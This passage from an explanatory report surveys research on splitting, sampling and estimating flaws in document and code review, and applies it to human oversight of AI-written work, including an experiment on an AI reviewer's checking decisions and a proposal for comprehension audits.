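A 40-page proposal has 780 pairs of pages. If two lawyers read 20 pages each, each can compare the 190 pairs in their own half, which leaves 400 pairs, or 51%, that neither can compare. The share rises to 77% with four readers and 90% with eight. Most pairs of pages are unrelated, but splitting by page separates many definitions from the clauses that rely on them.

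Splitting a code change among reviewers can also separate parts that need to be read together. *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) examined 15 pull requests in which many of the changed functions call one another, and found 110 calls where a reviewer would need to read the called function to understand the one that calls it. In 58 of these, the two functions were in different files, so giving each reviewer a few files could separate about half of the pairs. The figure would be lower for ordinary pull requests, because the researchers chose well-connected ones. In the typical pull request from a larger sample of 7,490, only 30% of the changed functions were connected to another changed function.

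Both lawyers could instead read everything. Suppose a lawyer with an hour catches 70% of the single-page flaws in 20 pages but only 45% of those in 40 pages, the same rates that the random-search formula gave for 200 and 400 lines of code. If each lawyer reads half the contract, they catch 70% between them. If both read all of it, each catches 45%, and both miss a given flaw 30% of the time, so together they still catch 70%. But each also has a chance of noticing the problem with the Delivery Date.

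This calculation assumes that the lawyers miss flaws independently and don't get tired. Splitting would do better if both lawyers tended to skim the same dull pages, if their attention faded in the second half of a long document, or if each lawyer got the pages they knew most about.

### By purpose of the change

Programmers often combine several jobs in one pull request, such as fixing a bug and reorganising the code around it. Researchers call this a tangled change. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase and colleagues tested whether reviewers do better when the author separates the jobs.

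The researchers recruited 12 professional developers, six PhD students and ten master's students to review a change to a small arcade game written in Java. Each participant first added three features to the game to learn how it worked. The change covered about 100 lines in seven files. It gave one of the enemies a new way of choosing its moves and moved some code shared by all the enemies into one place. The researchers planted three flaws in the change. They randomly gave half of the participants a single pull request containing both parts of the change and the other half two pull requests with one part each. There was no time limit, and the researchers recorded everyone's screen.

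| | One combined pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 14 |
| Flaws found, out of 42 chances | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

The only statistically significant difference in the table is in false alarms. Both groups understood the purpose of the change equally well, judging by a questionnaire afterwards, and took about the same time to find their first flaw. People with separate pull requests took longer to find a second flaw, perhaps because they had to switch to the other request, but only six people in each group found a second one, so the difference could be due to chance. Only one person found the third flaw.

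The experiment had too few participants to rule out a meaningful effect on detection in either direction. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about 12 percentage points in favour of splitting to 26 points against it. The result for false alarms is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers compared six measures of performance without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Even if splitting affected none of them, six independent tests would produce at least one result this strong about 17% of the time.

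The recordings show that people with separate pull requests more often opened related files to see how the code fitted together, which plausibly explains why they raised fewer false alarms. One person with the combined request wrongly objected that only one class used a certain method. Looking at the other classes that used it would have prevented the comment.

Everyone in the experiment reviewed the same 100 lines, so it tested how to group code rather than how much to review. Di Biase and colleagues suggest that separating jobs might matter more in larger or more complex changes, or for someone who reviews many changes a day. They also cite an earlier study by Tao and Kim in which students given separated changes did better on review tasks in about the same time.

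The same person also reviewed both pull requests. If different people had reviewed them, both might have missed that the new enemy relied on code the other request had moved. Very small pieces can leave out too much context even for one reader. Rahman and colleagues advise authors to keep enough context in each piece for a reviewer to judge whether it is correct.

### Reading order and grouping

Reviewers who have to read the whole change may still benefit from seeing related files together. In an earlier survey, *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), the same researchers asked 1,355 developers from 67 countries about the alphabetical order in which most review tools list files. Only 10.2% of those who rated this order called it optimal, and 53.9% said it was not. The share who called it optimal was no higher among people who followed it. The most popular alternatives were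 ordering files by their dependencies on each other and grouping them by module.

The survey is weaker evidence that alphabetical order makes people miss flaws. When asked whether file order had ever affected their ability to find bugs, only about 8% of reviewers said yes. The survey's summary reports that 63.9% were concerned about missing bugs because of the order, but that figure includes those who answered "maybe". Reviewers who never noticed a bug couldn't have known whether the order was to blame, so "maybe" is a reasonable answer, but it isn't a report of missed bugs.

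Three other tasks that the developers complained about would be even harder for someone who had only some of the files. Asked what makes it hard to review several files, 37.7% mentioned working out the combined effect of the changes, 28.5% mentioned keeping track of how files depend on each other, and 21.8% mentioned checking that nothing was missing, such as a file that the author should have changed but didn't. One reviewer also described writing comments and then reaching a file that made them irrelevant, which is how a false alarm can arise when related code is far apart.

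Researchers have tested other orders, but mostly without counting flaws. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) used past reviews to compare alphabetical order with ordering files by how much of each had changed. On two measures, ordering by amount of change did better at putting the files that received comments near the top. Files near the top attract more comments because of their position, so if reviewers originally saw the files alphabetically, the comparison favoured alphabetical order and the result is more convincing. However, a file that received comments doesn't necessarily contain flaws.

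Gyawali and colleagues built a tool that groups code by function calls instead of by file. It starts with a function that no other changed function calls, then shows the functions it calls, the functions those call, and so on. Seven people each reviewed one pull request with the tool and another on GitHub, with 25 minutes for each. They found the tool made it easier to get an overview and to move between related functions. One participant spent a long time looking for a function on GitHub and gave up.

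The researchers told participants that the study was about how people made sense of a change, not how many problems they could find, so it has no detection rate. The tool attached code outside any function to whichever group used it most, which made some participants feel that it had left out parts of the change. Of these tests of order and grouping, only the one by Baum and colleagues counted flaws, and it was inconclusive.

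### By type of flaw

A team can also give everyone the whole document but ask each person to look for something different, usually by assigning checklists or perspectives. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) contrasts both methods with ad hoc reading, in which reviewers rely on their own interests and experience. With a checklist, the reviewer works through a list of qualities and common mistakes. In perspective-based reading, the reviewer takes the role of someone who will use the document, such as a designer, tester or customer.

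A reviewer who reads from a particular perspective has a task to do while reading. A tester, for example, works out how to test each requirement, as *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020) describes. If the document says that a website must "respond quickly", the tester will find no way to test that. Someone reading as a customer might accept that sentence but notice that the document doesn't include a way to cancel an order.

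Simply telling reviewers what to look for can have a large effect. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review 160 lines of Java that let users register for a website. They planted two security flaws in the code. It wrote users' passwords and email addresses to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break. They gave some participants no instructions about security and asked the rest to look for security problems. They also gave some of the second group a checklist and asked them to work through every item.

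| Instructions | People | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a seven-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Most of the improvement came from the instruction. The checklists added no detectable benefit, even though the shorter one contained only items relevant to this code. With the instruction, the average detection rate for the two flaws rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about 4.5. Braz and colleagues say the instruction made people eight times as likely to find a flaw, but that figure refers to the odds.

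It is unclear whether concentrating on security made people miss other flaws, because the researchers had removed other problems from the code. If the code had also contained a mistake in the registration rules, the people looking for security problems might have caught it less often than the other participants. A company that splits reviews by type of flaw would need someone to look for each type, including types that nobody thought to list.

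Anyone splitting a proposal would also need to make clear who has which job. One participant who had no instructions about security missed the MD5 flaw and explained, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." That's a sensible assumption at a company with a security team that reads every change, but elsewhere the flaw would get through.

Other experiments also provide little evidence that checklists alone help much. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers found 35% of the flaws with a checklist and 43% without one, but the difference was not significant. The paper cites two earlier experiments on software requirements in which checklists did not help either. But Braz and colleagues mention a student experiment in which checklist users found more flaws and raised half as many false alarms.

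Perspectives have a better record, at least for teams. *Using Inspection Technology* (2000) reports an experiment on software design documents in which teams found 58% of the flaws with perspectives and 43% with checklists. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) reports three studies of code review with a total of 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. The teams with perspectives again found more flaws, and the researchers calculated that each flaw took less effort to find. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) lists several more experiments that favour perspectives, including one with 50 students and one with professional developers.

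Not every experiment had this result. The 2009 paper on checklists also describes an experiment on design documents in which readers found 70% of the flaws with a checklist and 69% with a perspective, although the checklist took longer.

These results may be less contradictory than they seem, because assigning different perspectives could help a team find more flaws without helping any one reader find more. Suppose a document has ten flaws and each of three readers finds four. If they all use the same checklist and find the same four, the team's total is four. If a tester, a designer and a customer each find four with little overlap, the total could be eight or nine. An experiment that scored only individuals would show no difference between the two methods.

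A perspective can also focus reviewers' effort on the most harmful flaws. In usage-based reading, reviewers work through users' tasks, starting with the most important. *A replicated experiment of usage-based and checklist-based reading* (Thelin, Andersson and colleagues, 2004) reports that reviewers in the original experiment found the flaws most critical to users faster and more often with this method than with a checklist.

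### Beginners with a checklist at medical journals

Medical journals can divide up the work of reviewing a randomised trial by using CONSORT, a guideline that lists what the trial's report should include. Missing information is easy to overlook in a paper, as missing protections are in a contract. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) tested whether beginners could take over checking papers against this list from experienced reviewers.

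They recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a trial report. Each took a short online course, then used a tool called COBPeer to check one manuscript, with instructions to spend no more than 30 minutes. The tool breaks eight important CONSORT topics into specific questions, such as whether the manuscript reports harmful effects of the treatment. The ninth check is whether the manuscript's main outcome matches the registered one. To compare the beginners with the journals' own reviewers of the same manuscripts, the study team checked both sets of reviews against the judgements of pairs of specialists.

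On the eight reporting topics, the beginners detected 86% of the gaps, compared with 20% for the journals' reviewers. But the beginners also wrongly flagged 39% of the adequate items, compared with 23% for the journals' reviewers.

Even so, the beginners' objections were more likely to be right than those of the journals' reviewers. Over all nine checks, 352 of the beginners' 593 objections (59%) were correct, compared with 80 of the reviewers' 211 (38%). The reviewers objected to about 19% of the inadequate items and 20% of the adequate ones, so their comments on reporting did not show where the gaps were.

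The comparison between beginners and experts is uneven. Nobody had specifically asked the journals' reviewers to check these items, and they had the rest of the paper to judge. The beginners had one narrow task, training for it and a tool, and they knew they were in a study. The experiment can't show how much each of these helped. The journals had an advantage too, because their figures combine the comments of about 2.5 reviewers per manuscript, while each beginner worked alone.

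Most of the beginners' false alarms came from certain questions. On harmful effects, they caught 97% of the gaps but also objected to 92% of the adequate reports, so their objections barely helped an editor tell incomplete reports from adequate ones. On trial registration, they caught 89% of the gaps and objected to only 5% of the adequate reports. The tool counted a topic as incomplete if any detail was missing, whereas the specialists objected only to gaps that would seriously hinder later researchers. Rewording the strictest questions might remove many false alarms.

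Chauvin and colleagues suggest that journals could have beginners check the reporting first, so that senior reviewers can concentrate on problems that require expertise. They didn't test whether senior reviewers would then find more of those problems. The beginners' comments would also take time to sort, since about two in five were wrong.

### By claim

The smallest practical part is a single claim. A reviewer might check the sentence "The trial enrolled 412 patients" against the page that should support it. Many people can share the work, and nobody has to keep a long document in mind.

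In *LongEval* (2023), Krishna, Bransom and colleagues tested part-by-part checking on summaries of long texts. When people gave each summary one overall score for how faithful it was to the original, their scores for the same summary had a standard deviation of 18.5 points out of 100. When they judged each summary clause by clause and the researchers averaged the results, the standard deviation fell to 6.8.

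Some of this improvement is probably due to averaging. If a summary has 30 clauses and someone misjudges one, the score changes by only about three points. Averaging is useful for comparing summaries but less useful for deciding whether to approve one, because a summary with 29 correct claims and one false claim that a drug is safe would still score 97%. Closer agreement also doesn't mean that people caught more mistakes.

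Checking every claim is also slow, as it was for the specialists who checked AI-written research reports for Huang and colleagues. Splitting an answer into smaller checks does not guarantee that people will catch more errors. The redesigned view of agent work listed the requirements separately, but people caught the same share of wrong answers as before.

Some flaws also don't belong to any one claim. Imagine a report that recommends buying a company because its revenue grew by 20% and its costs by only 5%. Both figures are correct, but the report doesn't mention that half of the revenue came from a customer who has since left. Someone who checks each figure against the accounts will approve both. To find the flaw, they would have to consider the report as a whole and ask what else a buyer would need to know.

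### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI divided long texts in another way. They trained a model to summarise a book section by section, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until only one was left. People wrote and compared summaries at the various stages to train the model, and could do so without reading the whole book because each stage involved only a short text. The aim was to explore how people might supervise AI on tasks that take too long to check directly.

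The model produced sensible summaries of entire books, though only about 5% matched the quality of summaries written by people. The method is now mainly of historical interest for writing summaries, since current models can process a whole book at once. But a manager who approves a 300-page plan based on ten chapter summaries uses much the same structure.

When a proposal is split into parts, a detail may look unimportant until a later part makes it matter. Suppose chapter 2 of a detective novel mentions that the gardener has a key to the house, and the solution in chapter 19 depends on it. A person checking the summary of chapter 2 could reasonably accept one that leaves out the key. A person checking the next stage sees only the summaries, so they don't know about the key. Both can do their jobs properly and still miss the omission.

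Later work on book summaries returned to checking individual claims, but with people who had already read the whole book. For *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues hired such readers to check 3,158 claims in AI-written summaries of 26 books. Most of the false claims were about events or a character's state, and disproving them generally required indirect reasoning about the story. Someone given only a false claim and one matching passage might well have accepted it.

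### Catching flaws between the parts

The buyer in the contract example could reduce the risk by having both lawyers read some of the same pages. If the definitions are on pages 1 to 5, both lawyers could read those, and the one with page 40 would know what "Delivery Date" means. This would raise the total from 40 pages to 45. An overlap in the middle of the contract, say pages 18 to 23, would add about as much reading but wouldn't help catch this flaw. Overlap therefore works best when someone knows in advance which pages the others depend on.

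Gyawali and colleagues' tool uses overlap in this way. A function that two groups of code rely on appears in both, so a reviewer can follow either group without looking elsewhere. But this confused one participant when the code itself was also repetitive: "I was not sure where the repetition was coming from." The study did not count flaws, so it doesn't show whether the overlap helped anyone catch them.

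Another remedy is an interface list, in which each reader records the definitions, commitments and assumptions in their part. The lawyer with page 3 would write "Delivery Date: the day the parts leave the factory", and the lawyer with page 40 would write "Ten days to inspect, counted from the day the parts arrive". Anyone comparing the two lists would quickly see the conflict.

The list works only if the second lawyer writes down the assumption, and people often don't notice they have made one. A form with a space for the meaning of every defined term would be safer than one with a space for "any assumptions". None of the experiments described here tested such a list. In the closest one, by Ghosh and colleagues, asking people about the assumptions in an AI system's plan was not clearly better than asking them nothing.

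An AI system could write the list much faster than the lawyers could. But if it misread page 40, the list would repeat the mistake, just as the ticks did in the redesigned view of agent work.

The buyer could also hire a third lawyer to read the whole contract only for consistency, as lawyers do in a final check before signing. The COBPeer study offers some support for this, because its ninth check required reviewers to compare two documents. In 36 of the 119 manuscripts, the main outcome differed from the one the authors had registered. The beginners caught 22 of these and the journals' reviewers caught four. The beginners also raised 19 false alarms on the other 83 manuscripts, while the journals' reviewers raised two.

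However, the tool specified which two things the beginners should compare. The people who looked for contradictions in the stem cell trial had no such guidance and found fewer than 5% of them. A consistency reader is therefore likely to do much better with a list of specific comparisons, such as each deadline against the definition of the date it runs from, than with a general request to look for conflicts.

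When review time is limited, adding a consistency reader also leaves less time for reading each part. Suppose the contract has eight single-page flaws and two that span the halves, and the buyer can pay for only two hours of review. Two lawyers who each spent an hour on their own half would catch 70% of the single-page flaws, or 5.6, and neither of the others. If each gave up 20 minutes to a consistency reader, they would catch 55%, or 4.4. The consistency reader would have to catch at least 60% of the cross-part flaws to make up the difference, and programmers caught only 21 to 35% of such flaws in the larger changes that Baum and colleagues tested. But one flaw that prevents the buyer from rejecting defective parts could cost more than several smaller ones, so the third reader might still be worth hiring.

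## Reading a sample and estimating what was missed

Even when a team splits up a proposal, someone has to read every part. When there isn't time for that, a reviewer can read a random sample. She will miss most of the flaws, but she can estimate how common they are and decide whether the proposal needs a full review.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose a report has 100 sections and a reviewer reads 20 of them, chosen at random. If only one section has a flaw, she has a 20% chance of reading it. If ten sections have flaws, the chance that she misses all ten is 80/100 × 79/99 × … × 71/91, or about 10%, so she has about a 90% chance of reading at least one of them.

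| Sections with a flaw, out of 100 | Chance that she reads at least one | Chance that she reports at least one, if she catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14% |
| 5 | 68% | 53% |
| 10 | 90% | 79% |
| 20 | 99% | 96% |

Reading a sample is a good way to find out that a report is bad, but correcting only the flaws found in the sample would barely improve it. If ten sections are flawed, a reviewer would on average read two of them and report 1.4 flaws, leaving 8.6 in the report. The sensible response is to send back the whole report or have all of it reviewed.

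The sample also has to be random. If she read the first 20 sections, she would learn little about the other 80, which might contain all the difficult calculations.

Flaws that involve more than one part of a document are especially hard to catch by reading a random sample of pages. To notice that page 40 of a 100-page contract contradicts page 3, a reviewer needs to read both pages, and a random sample of 20 pages will include both only 3.8% of the time. She would do better to pick a few defined terms or deadlines at random and follow each one through the whole contract.

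### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a reviewer reads 60 pages chosen at random from several thousand and finds nothing wrong. If 5% of the pages had flaws, she would get 60 sound pages only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). She can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the pages have flaws.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of items checked. Lijo gives the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which comes to 4.9% for 60 items. A rate below 5% can still mean up to about 50 flawed pages in every thousand.

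The rule assumes that the reader misses nothing. If she catches only 70% of flaws and the true rate is 7%, she will find flaws on about 4.9% of pages, so finding none in 60 pages shows only that the true rate is below about 7%. To bring the limit back to 5%, she would have to read about 85 pages without finding a flaw. If she catches only 30%, roughly the share of major flaws that the *BMJ*'s reviewers caught, finding none in 60 pages would be consistent with flaws on up to 16% of pages.

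When a reader finds no flaws in a sample, the result is hard to interpret unless the team knows what share of flaws that reader catches. The team can estimate that share by comparing two reviewers' findings or by planting flaws.

### Comparing two reviewers

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then counting how many of the next catch have marks. The same method, called capture-recapture, works for flaws if two people review a document separately. The flaws the first reviewer finds correspond to the marked animals.

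Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 flaws and the second finds ten, with six in common. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, so he seems to catch about half of the flaws. If his ten are half of the total, the document has 20. In general, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers each reviewer found and *m* is the number they both found. Together the two reviewers found 16 different flaws, so about four remain unseen.

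With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If the reviewers had both found five of the same flaws instead of six, the estimate would be 24 flaws with seven unseen. With seven in common, it would be 17 with two unseen. False alarms also distort the estimate. If two of the second reviewer's ten comments were false alarms that the first reviewer didn't share, the correct estimate would be 16 flaws with two unseen. Someone therefore has to check the comments first and decide when two differently worded comments describe the same flaw.

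The formula also assumes independence, meaning that the second reviewer is equally likely to catch a flaw whether or not the first one did. This is rarely true, because some flaws are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose a document has 20 easy flaws, which each reviewer catches 80% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each catches 20% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 20 flaws, and 13.6 of these are found by both. The formula then estimates a total of about 29 flaws, with only about three unseen, when the reviewers have actually missed nearly 14 of the 40.

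The estimate would stay the same if the document had ten more flaws that neither reviewer could recognise. It is therefore too low when both reviewers are unable to see the same kinds of flaws.

Reviewers who look for different things cause the opposite error. A tester and a customer may find almost none of the same flaws, and the formula would then greatly overestimate how many they missed. The formula is therefore a poor fit for perspective-based reading.

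### Tests of these estimates

Two-reviewer estimates and their extensions to larger groups are the best-tested methods in this section, although mostly on software documents. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used reviews by professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They reviewed software requirements documents of 16 to 27 pages, each with 15 to 29 known flaws. The researchers formed every possible group of two reviewers, three reviewers and so on, and compared each group's estimate with the true number of flaws.

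The estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate for groups of fewer than four reviewers. Briand and colleagues recommend a method called the jackknife, which accounts for some flaws being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it adds a fraction of the flaws that only one reviewer found to the total number of different flaws found. The fraction is a half with two reviewers and three quarters with four. In the example with 40 flaws, the jackknife estimate would average 33 with two reviewers and 38 with four. But few teams can spare four people to read the same long document, so most might have to use the method on a sample of pages.

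Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the estimates were too low. According to Briand and colleagues, people looked for 38 spelling and grammar errors planted in a text. Estimating separately for the errors that many people found and those that few found made the total more accurate, though still too low.

An inaccurate estimate may be good enough if the team only has to decide whether to review the document again. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, give the example of a team that wants its reviews to catch at least 57% of flaws, the average they cite for software inspections. If reviewers find 20 of 30 flaws and the formula estimates a total of 24, their detection rate appears to be 83% instead of 67%, but both rates exceed 57%, so the team is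 right to pass the document. If they find only 15 and the estimate is still 24, their rate appears to be 63% instead of 50%, and the team wrongly passes the document.

To see how often such decisions are right, El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 48,000 reviews by pairs of reviewers, varying how skilled the reviewers were and how hard the flaws were to find. The best method was a version of the two-reviewer formula by Chapman that corrects for small numbers:

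N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the reviewers who found 12 and 10 flaws, the estimate is about 19 instead of 20. Deciding this way whether to pass a document was better than always passing it, as most organisations did. In a cited survey at Hewlett-Packard, over half of respondents had never reviewed anything a second time.

Another option is to ask reviewers how much they think they found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which the median error of these guesses was zero. This is surprising because Blair and Maron's lawyers greatly overestimated how much their searches had found. One reason may be that software reviewers read the document themselves, while the lawyers saw only what their searches returned. But errors in both directions can be large even when the median error is zero, so a single reviewer's guess could still be far off.

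All of these methods except the guess require a record of which flaws each person found, but some companies record only how many. In *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, Gadrich and Katriel (2017) developed estimates for two reviewers when nobody recorded which flaws both had found, and studied them mathematically and in simulations.

### Planting flaws in everyday work

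A team with one reviewer can plant flaws to measure her detection rate. If a colleague hides ten flaws in a report and she finds seven, her rate is about 70%. If she also finds 14 real flaws, the report probably had about 20, so about six remain. Mills proposed this for software testing in 1972.

Repeating the test would let the team see whether her detection rate falls as her workload grows. For this reason, Naito recommends periodic checks with planted errors, after using records of past work to set reviewers' workload below the level where mistakes start to rise.

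However, ten planted flaws in one report are too few to measure a reviewer's detection rate precisely. If the reviewer finds seven, her true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. If she finds 70 out of 100 over several months, the range narrows to 60–79%. A team would therefore notice a gradual decline in her detection rate only after many reviews.

A bigger problem is that planted flaws may be unlike real ones. Briand and colleagues cite an objection by Musa and others that flaws planted in software are much easier to find than real ones. If the reviewer catches 70% of planted flaws but only 35% of real ones, the 14 real flaws she found are 35% of 40, and 26 remain instead of six.

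Some kinds of flaw can be much easier to catch than others. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs in which one figure might be wrong. When the wrong figure belonged to another company in the same brief, the reviewer caught it 89% of the time, because the same number then appeared twice. It caught other kinds, such as a figure from an earlier period, only 44 to 67% of the time.

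One remedy is to put real flaws back into documents. The NASA documents contained flaws that their authors had made or that developers had discovered later. Even these may be easier to find than the average flaw, since somebody eventually noticed them.

Planting flaws may also make reviewers more alert, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Reviewers would then catch a larger share of flaws during the test than in ordinary work.

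Someone also has to remove the planted flaws that the reviewer misses, or they could end up in a signed contract. The team could keep a list of planted flaws and block approval until they are all gone. But if a reviewer has changed three other clauses to match a planted deadline of 60 days, restoring the correct deadline of 30 days would leave those clauses wrong. It is safer to plant flaws in a copy that nobody will sign, although the reviewer's work on that copy is then useful only for the test.

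Many of the experiments described earlier planted flaws in work that people reviewed, but usually as a one-off test. The study by Huang and colleagues came closest to an ongoing measurement. In it, specialists checked claims in AI-written reports, knowing that some of the claims were hidden tests. None of these studies used planted flaws to track reviewers' detection rates on the job over months.

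### Using a sample to choose what to read

A team that can't read all its documents in full can use samples to decide which ones to finish. In the method Thelin, Petersson and Wohlin describe in *Sample-Driven Inspections*, reviewers read part of every document, estimate how many flaws each contains, and spend the rest of their time on the documents with the highest estimates.

In their example, a manager has five design documents of about ten pages each, with 5, 5, 10, 15 and 20 serious flaws. Reviewers read two pages of each and find 0, 1, 2, 1 and 3 flaws. The manager therefore chooses the documents with 10 and 20 flaws for full review, and wrongly passes over the one with 15. Even so, reviewers read 52% of the pages, and those pages contain about 64% of the flaws.

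Thelin and colleagues tested the method by simulating ten documents, each with 10 to 100 flaws, and reviewers who had time to read 55% of the pages. When reviewers of mixed ability first read 20% of each document, the pages they went on to read typically contained 68% of the flaws. Choosing documents at random would give 55%, and ranking them perfectly after the same sample would give about 73%. When flaws were bunched together within documents, making the sample less representative, the reviewers' figure was 63%.

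These percentages count all the flaws on the pages people read, including the ones they missed. The simulation's average reviewer catches about 30% of the flaws on a page. Sampling would improve her choice of pages but not that rate, so it would raise the share of all flaws she finds from 16.5% to about 20%.

The advantage also depends on the documents differing widely in how many flaws they contain. In the simulation, the worst had ten times as many as the best. But when Runeson and Thelin (2003), in *A case study using sampling to improve software inspection effectiveness*, applied the method to data from real inspections of requirements documents, it beat random choice in most cases, even though the flaws were fairly evenly spread. This is encouraging, but the result was calculated from past reviews. Thelin and colleagues wanted a controlled experiment in which people used the method,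 since their simulation could not show how best to choose the sample.

A team may also know in advance which parts are risky. Suppose it receives 1,000 AI-written code changes, of which 100 affect payments, and that 20 of the payment changes and 18 of the others are flawed. If reviewers can read only 100 changes, a random sample will include about four flawed ones, while reading all the payment changes will include 20.

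But the team would then learn nothing about the other 900 changes. If it assumed they were as bad as the payment changes, it would expect 180 flaws among them instead of 18. People who knew nobody read the other changes might also become careless with them.

The team could read 80 payment changes and a random 20 of the rest. It would still cover about 16 flawed changes and would have some check on the others. However, if those 20 were all clean, the flaw rate among the rest could still be as high as 14%. A random sample this small can reveal a very high flaw rate, but it can't show that the remaining changes are fine. However it divides its reading, the team should keep the two sets of results separate, because only the random sample shows how common flaws are in the changes it was drawn from.

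### When checking is worth the time

Another approach is to compare the cost of checking with the cost of letting errors through. Lijo's model of a worker checking AI drafts gives an error rate below which it isn't worth checking at all:

q† = κ / (c − R)

Here κ is the average time to find an error, *R* the time to repair it, and *c* the time to clean up an error that ships. With Lijo's figures of five, ten and 600 minutes, the limit *q*† is 0.85%. When the AI system's error rate *q* is above this limit, the best checking time is κ ln(*q*/*q*†). That is about 12 minutes per draft for a system that errs 10% of the time, and less than one minute for a system that errs 1% of the time.

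Errors go uncaught in 0.85% of drafts in both cases, so a better AI system saves the worker time but does not make the finished work more accurate until it errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts. Making errors easier to find, for example by linking each figure to its source, would reduce the number that go uncaught.

The worker also has to know the error rate. If she believes it is 1% when it is actually 10%, she saves about 12 minutes per draft on checking and repairs but has a net loss of 33.5 minutes once cleanup time is included. If she overestimates the rate by a factor of ten, she loses only about seven minutes. To justify not checking at all, she would need a reader who misses nothing to find 352 drafts in a row clean, according to the exact form of the rule of three.

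Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked briefs that each contained nine financial figures, and it could look up each figure in the companies' filings. Its instructions were to count each lookup as three minutes and an error that reached the client as ten hours. Checking all nine figures would therefore take 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

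The reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing. When told that 2% of briefs were wrong, it checked nothing in about three quarters of cases. At 5%, it checked everything in just over half of cases, and at 10% and above it always checked everything. Looking up a single figure would have been a reasonable compromise at low error rates, since one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors in a separate test.

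Lijo then gave the reviewer briefs of which 30% were wrong, but told it the rate was 3%. It made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of all briefs went out with a wrong figure. When told the true rate, it let no wrong briefs through. Given the costs in its instructions, checking nothing was a sensible response to a rate of 3%, so the fault lay in the false rate rather than the reviewer's reasoning. When a third set of instructions warned it to treat such figures as unverified, it called the 3% unverified but still checked nothing in 26 of 40 reviews.

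The drafting model, when left alone, made no errors in 140 briefs. If these count as independent tests, its true error rate is probably below about 2.1%, less than half the rate at which a full check would be worthwhile. The review could have been skipped, but only because a separate program had compared every figure with the filings.

Lijo collected no data on people. They might check more gradually than the AI reviewer did, and in most jobs nobody tells them the error rate or how much harm a mistake would do.

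### Limiting what enters review

If a company reads only a sample and approves the rest, most of its work goes ahead unread. Naito argues instead for limiting reviewers' hours and making unread work wait. A patent office might limit its examiners to a total of 100 hours of review a week and carry unfinished applications over to the next. Each application would then get a proper review, though some might be reviewed late.

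If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers would give them only 2.6 more years before they can't keep up. Even a one-off cut of 95% in the work would give them 11.4 more years. A limit on how many applications each person may submit has a longer-lasting effect because it slows the growth itself.

Naito would also count features such as claims, pages and references, and require an extra step for unusually large applications. In the paper's example, applicants wait in person at an office for a time that depends on the size of the application. Naito offers this only to show that such a step is possible, and acknowledges that it would be hard on disabled applicants and those who live far away.

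Limits on the number or length of AI-written proposals could make them denser, judging by how patent applicants have responded to fees. In 2008, the European Patent Office introduced fees for applications with many claims. Applicants then filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Descriptions have grown longer for two decades where patent offices charge for claims but effectively not for length.

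In Naito's simulation, combining submission limits with the size rule delayed the overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. If applicants learned to get around the size rule within about six years, the combination outperformed hiring alone in fewer than half of the runs. Naito chose the ranges for growth and evasion rather than measuring them, and nobody has tested whether people catch more flaws under such a limit.

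The limit also can't stop the queue from growing. If applications keep increasing faster than review hours, the office must turn more away or let the wait get longer. A company that runs its own AI agents is in a better position than a patent office, because it can tell the agents to stop producing changes while the review queue is full.

### Questioning the people responsible

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes sampling pieces of work at companies that build advanced AI and testing whether the people responsible understand them. A piece of work might be an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and might include many pull requests.

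Auditors would study the work first, then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of up to about 90 minutes. They would ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it could fail. The team could use AI tools to find and display files but not to answer questions. At least one person would have to understand each important aspect. If nobody did, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team fixed the problem.

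The paper calculates how many random audits a company would need to find at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail an audit | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
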